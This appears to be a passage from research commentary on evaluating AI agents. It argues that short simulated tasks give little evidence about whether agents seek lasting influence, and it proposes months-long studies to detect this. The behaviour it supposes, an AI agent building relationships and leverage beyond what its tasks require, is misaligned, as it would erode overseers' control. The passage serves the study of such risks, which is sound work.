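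The absence of such behaviour is weak evidence, though, because hardly any of these agents had a chance to show it. A simulated email agent runs for only a few messages, and even the main July agent worked on one challenge for at most a few days. To look for a lasting interest in influence, researchers would have to run agents for months on many different tasks, including some that need nobody's help, and leave them free to build relationships that no current task requires. They would also have to watch how the agents used those relationships after the work was finished.
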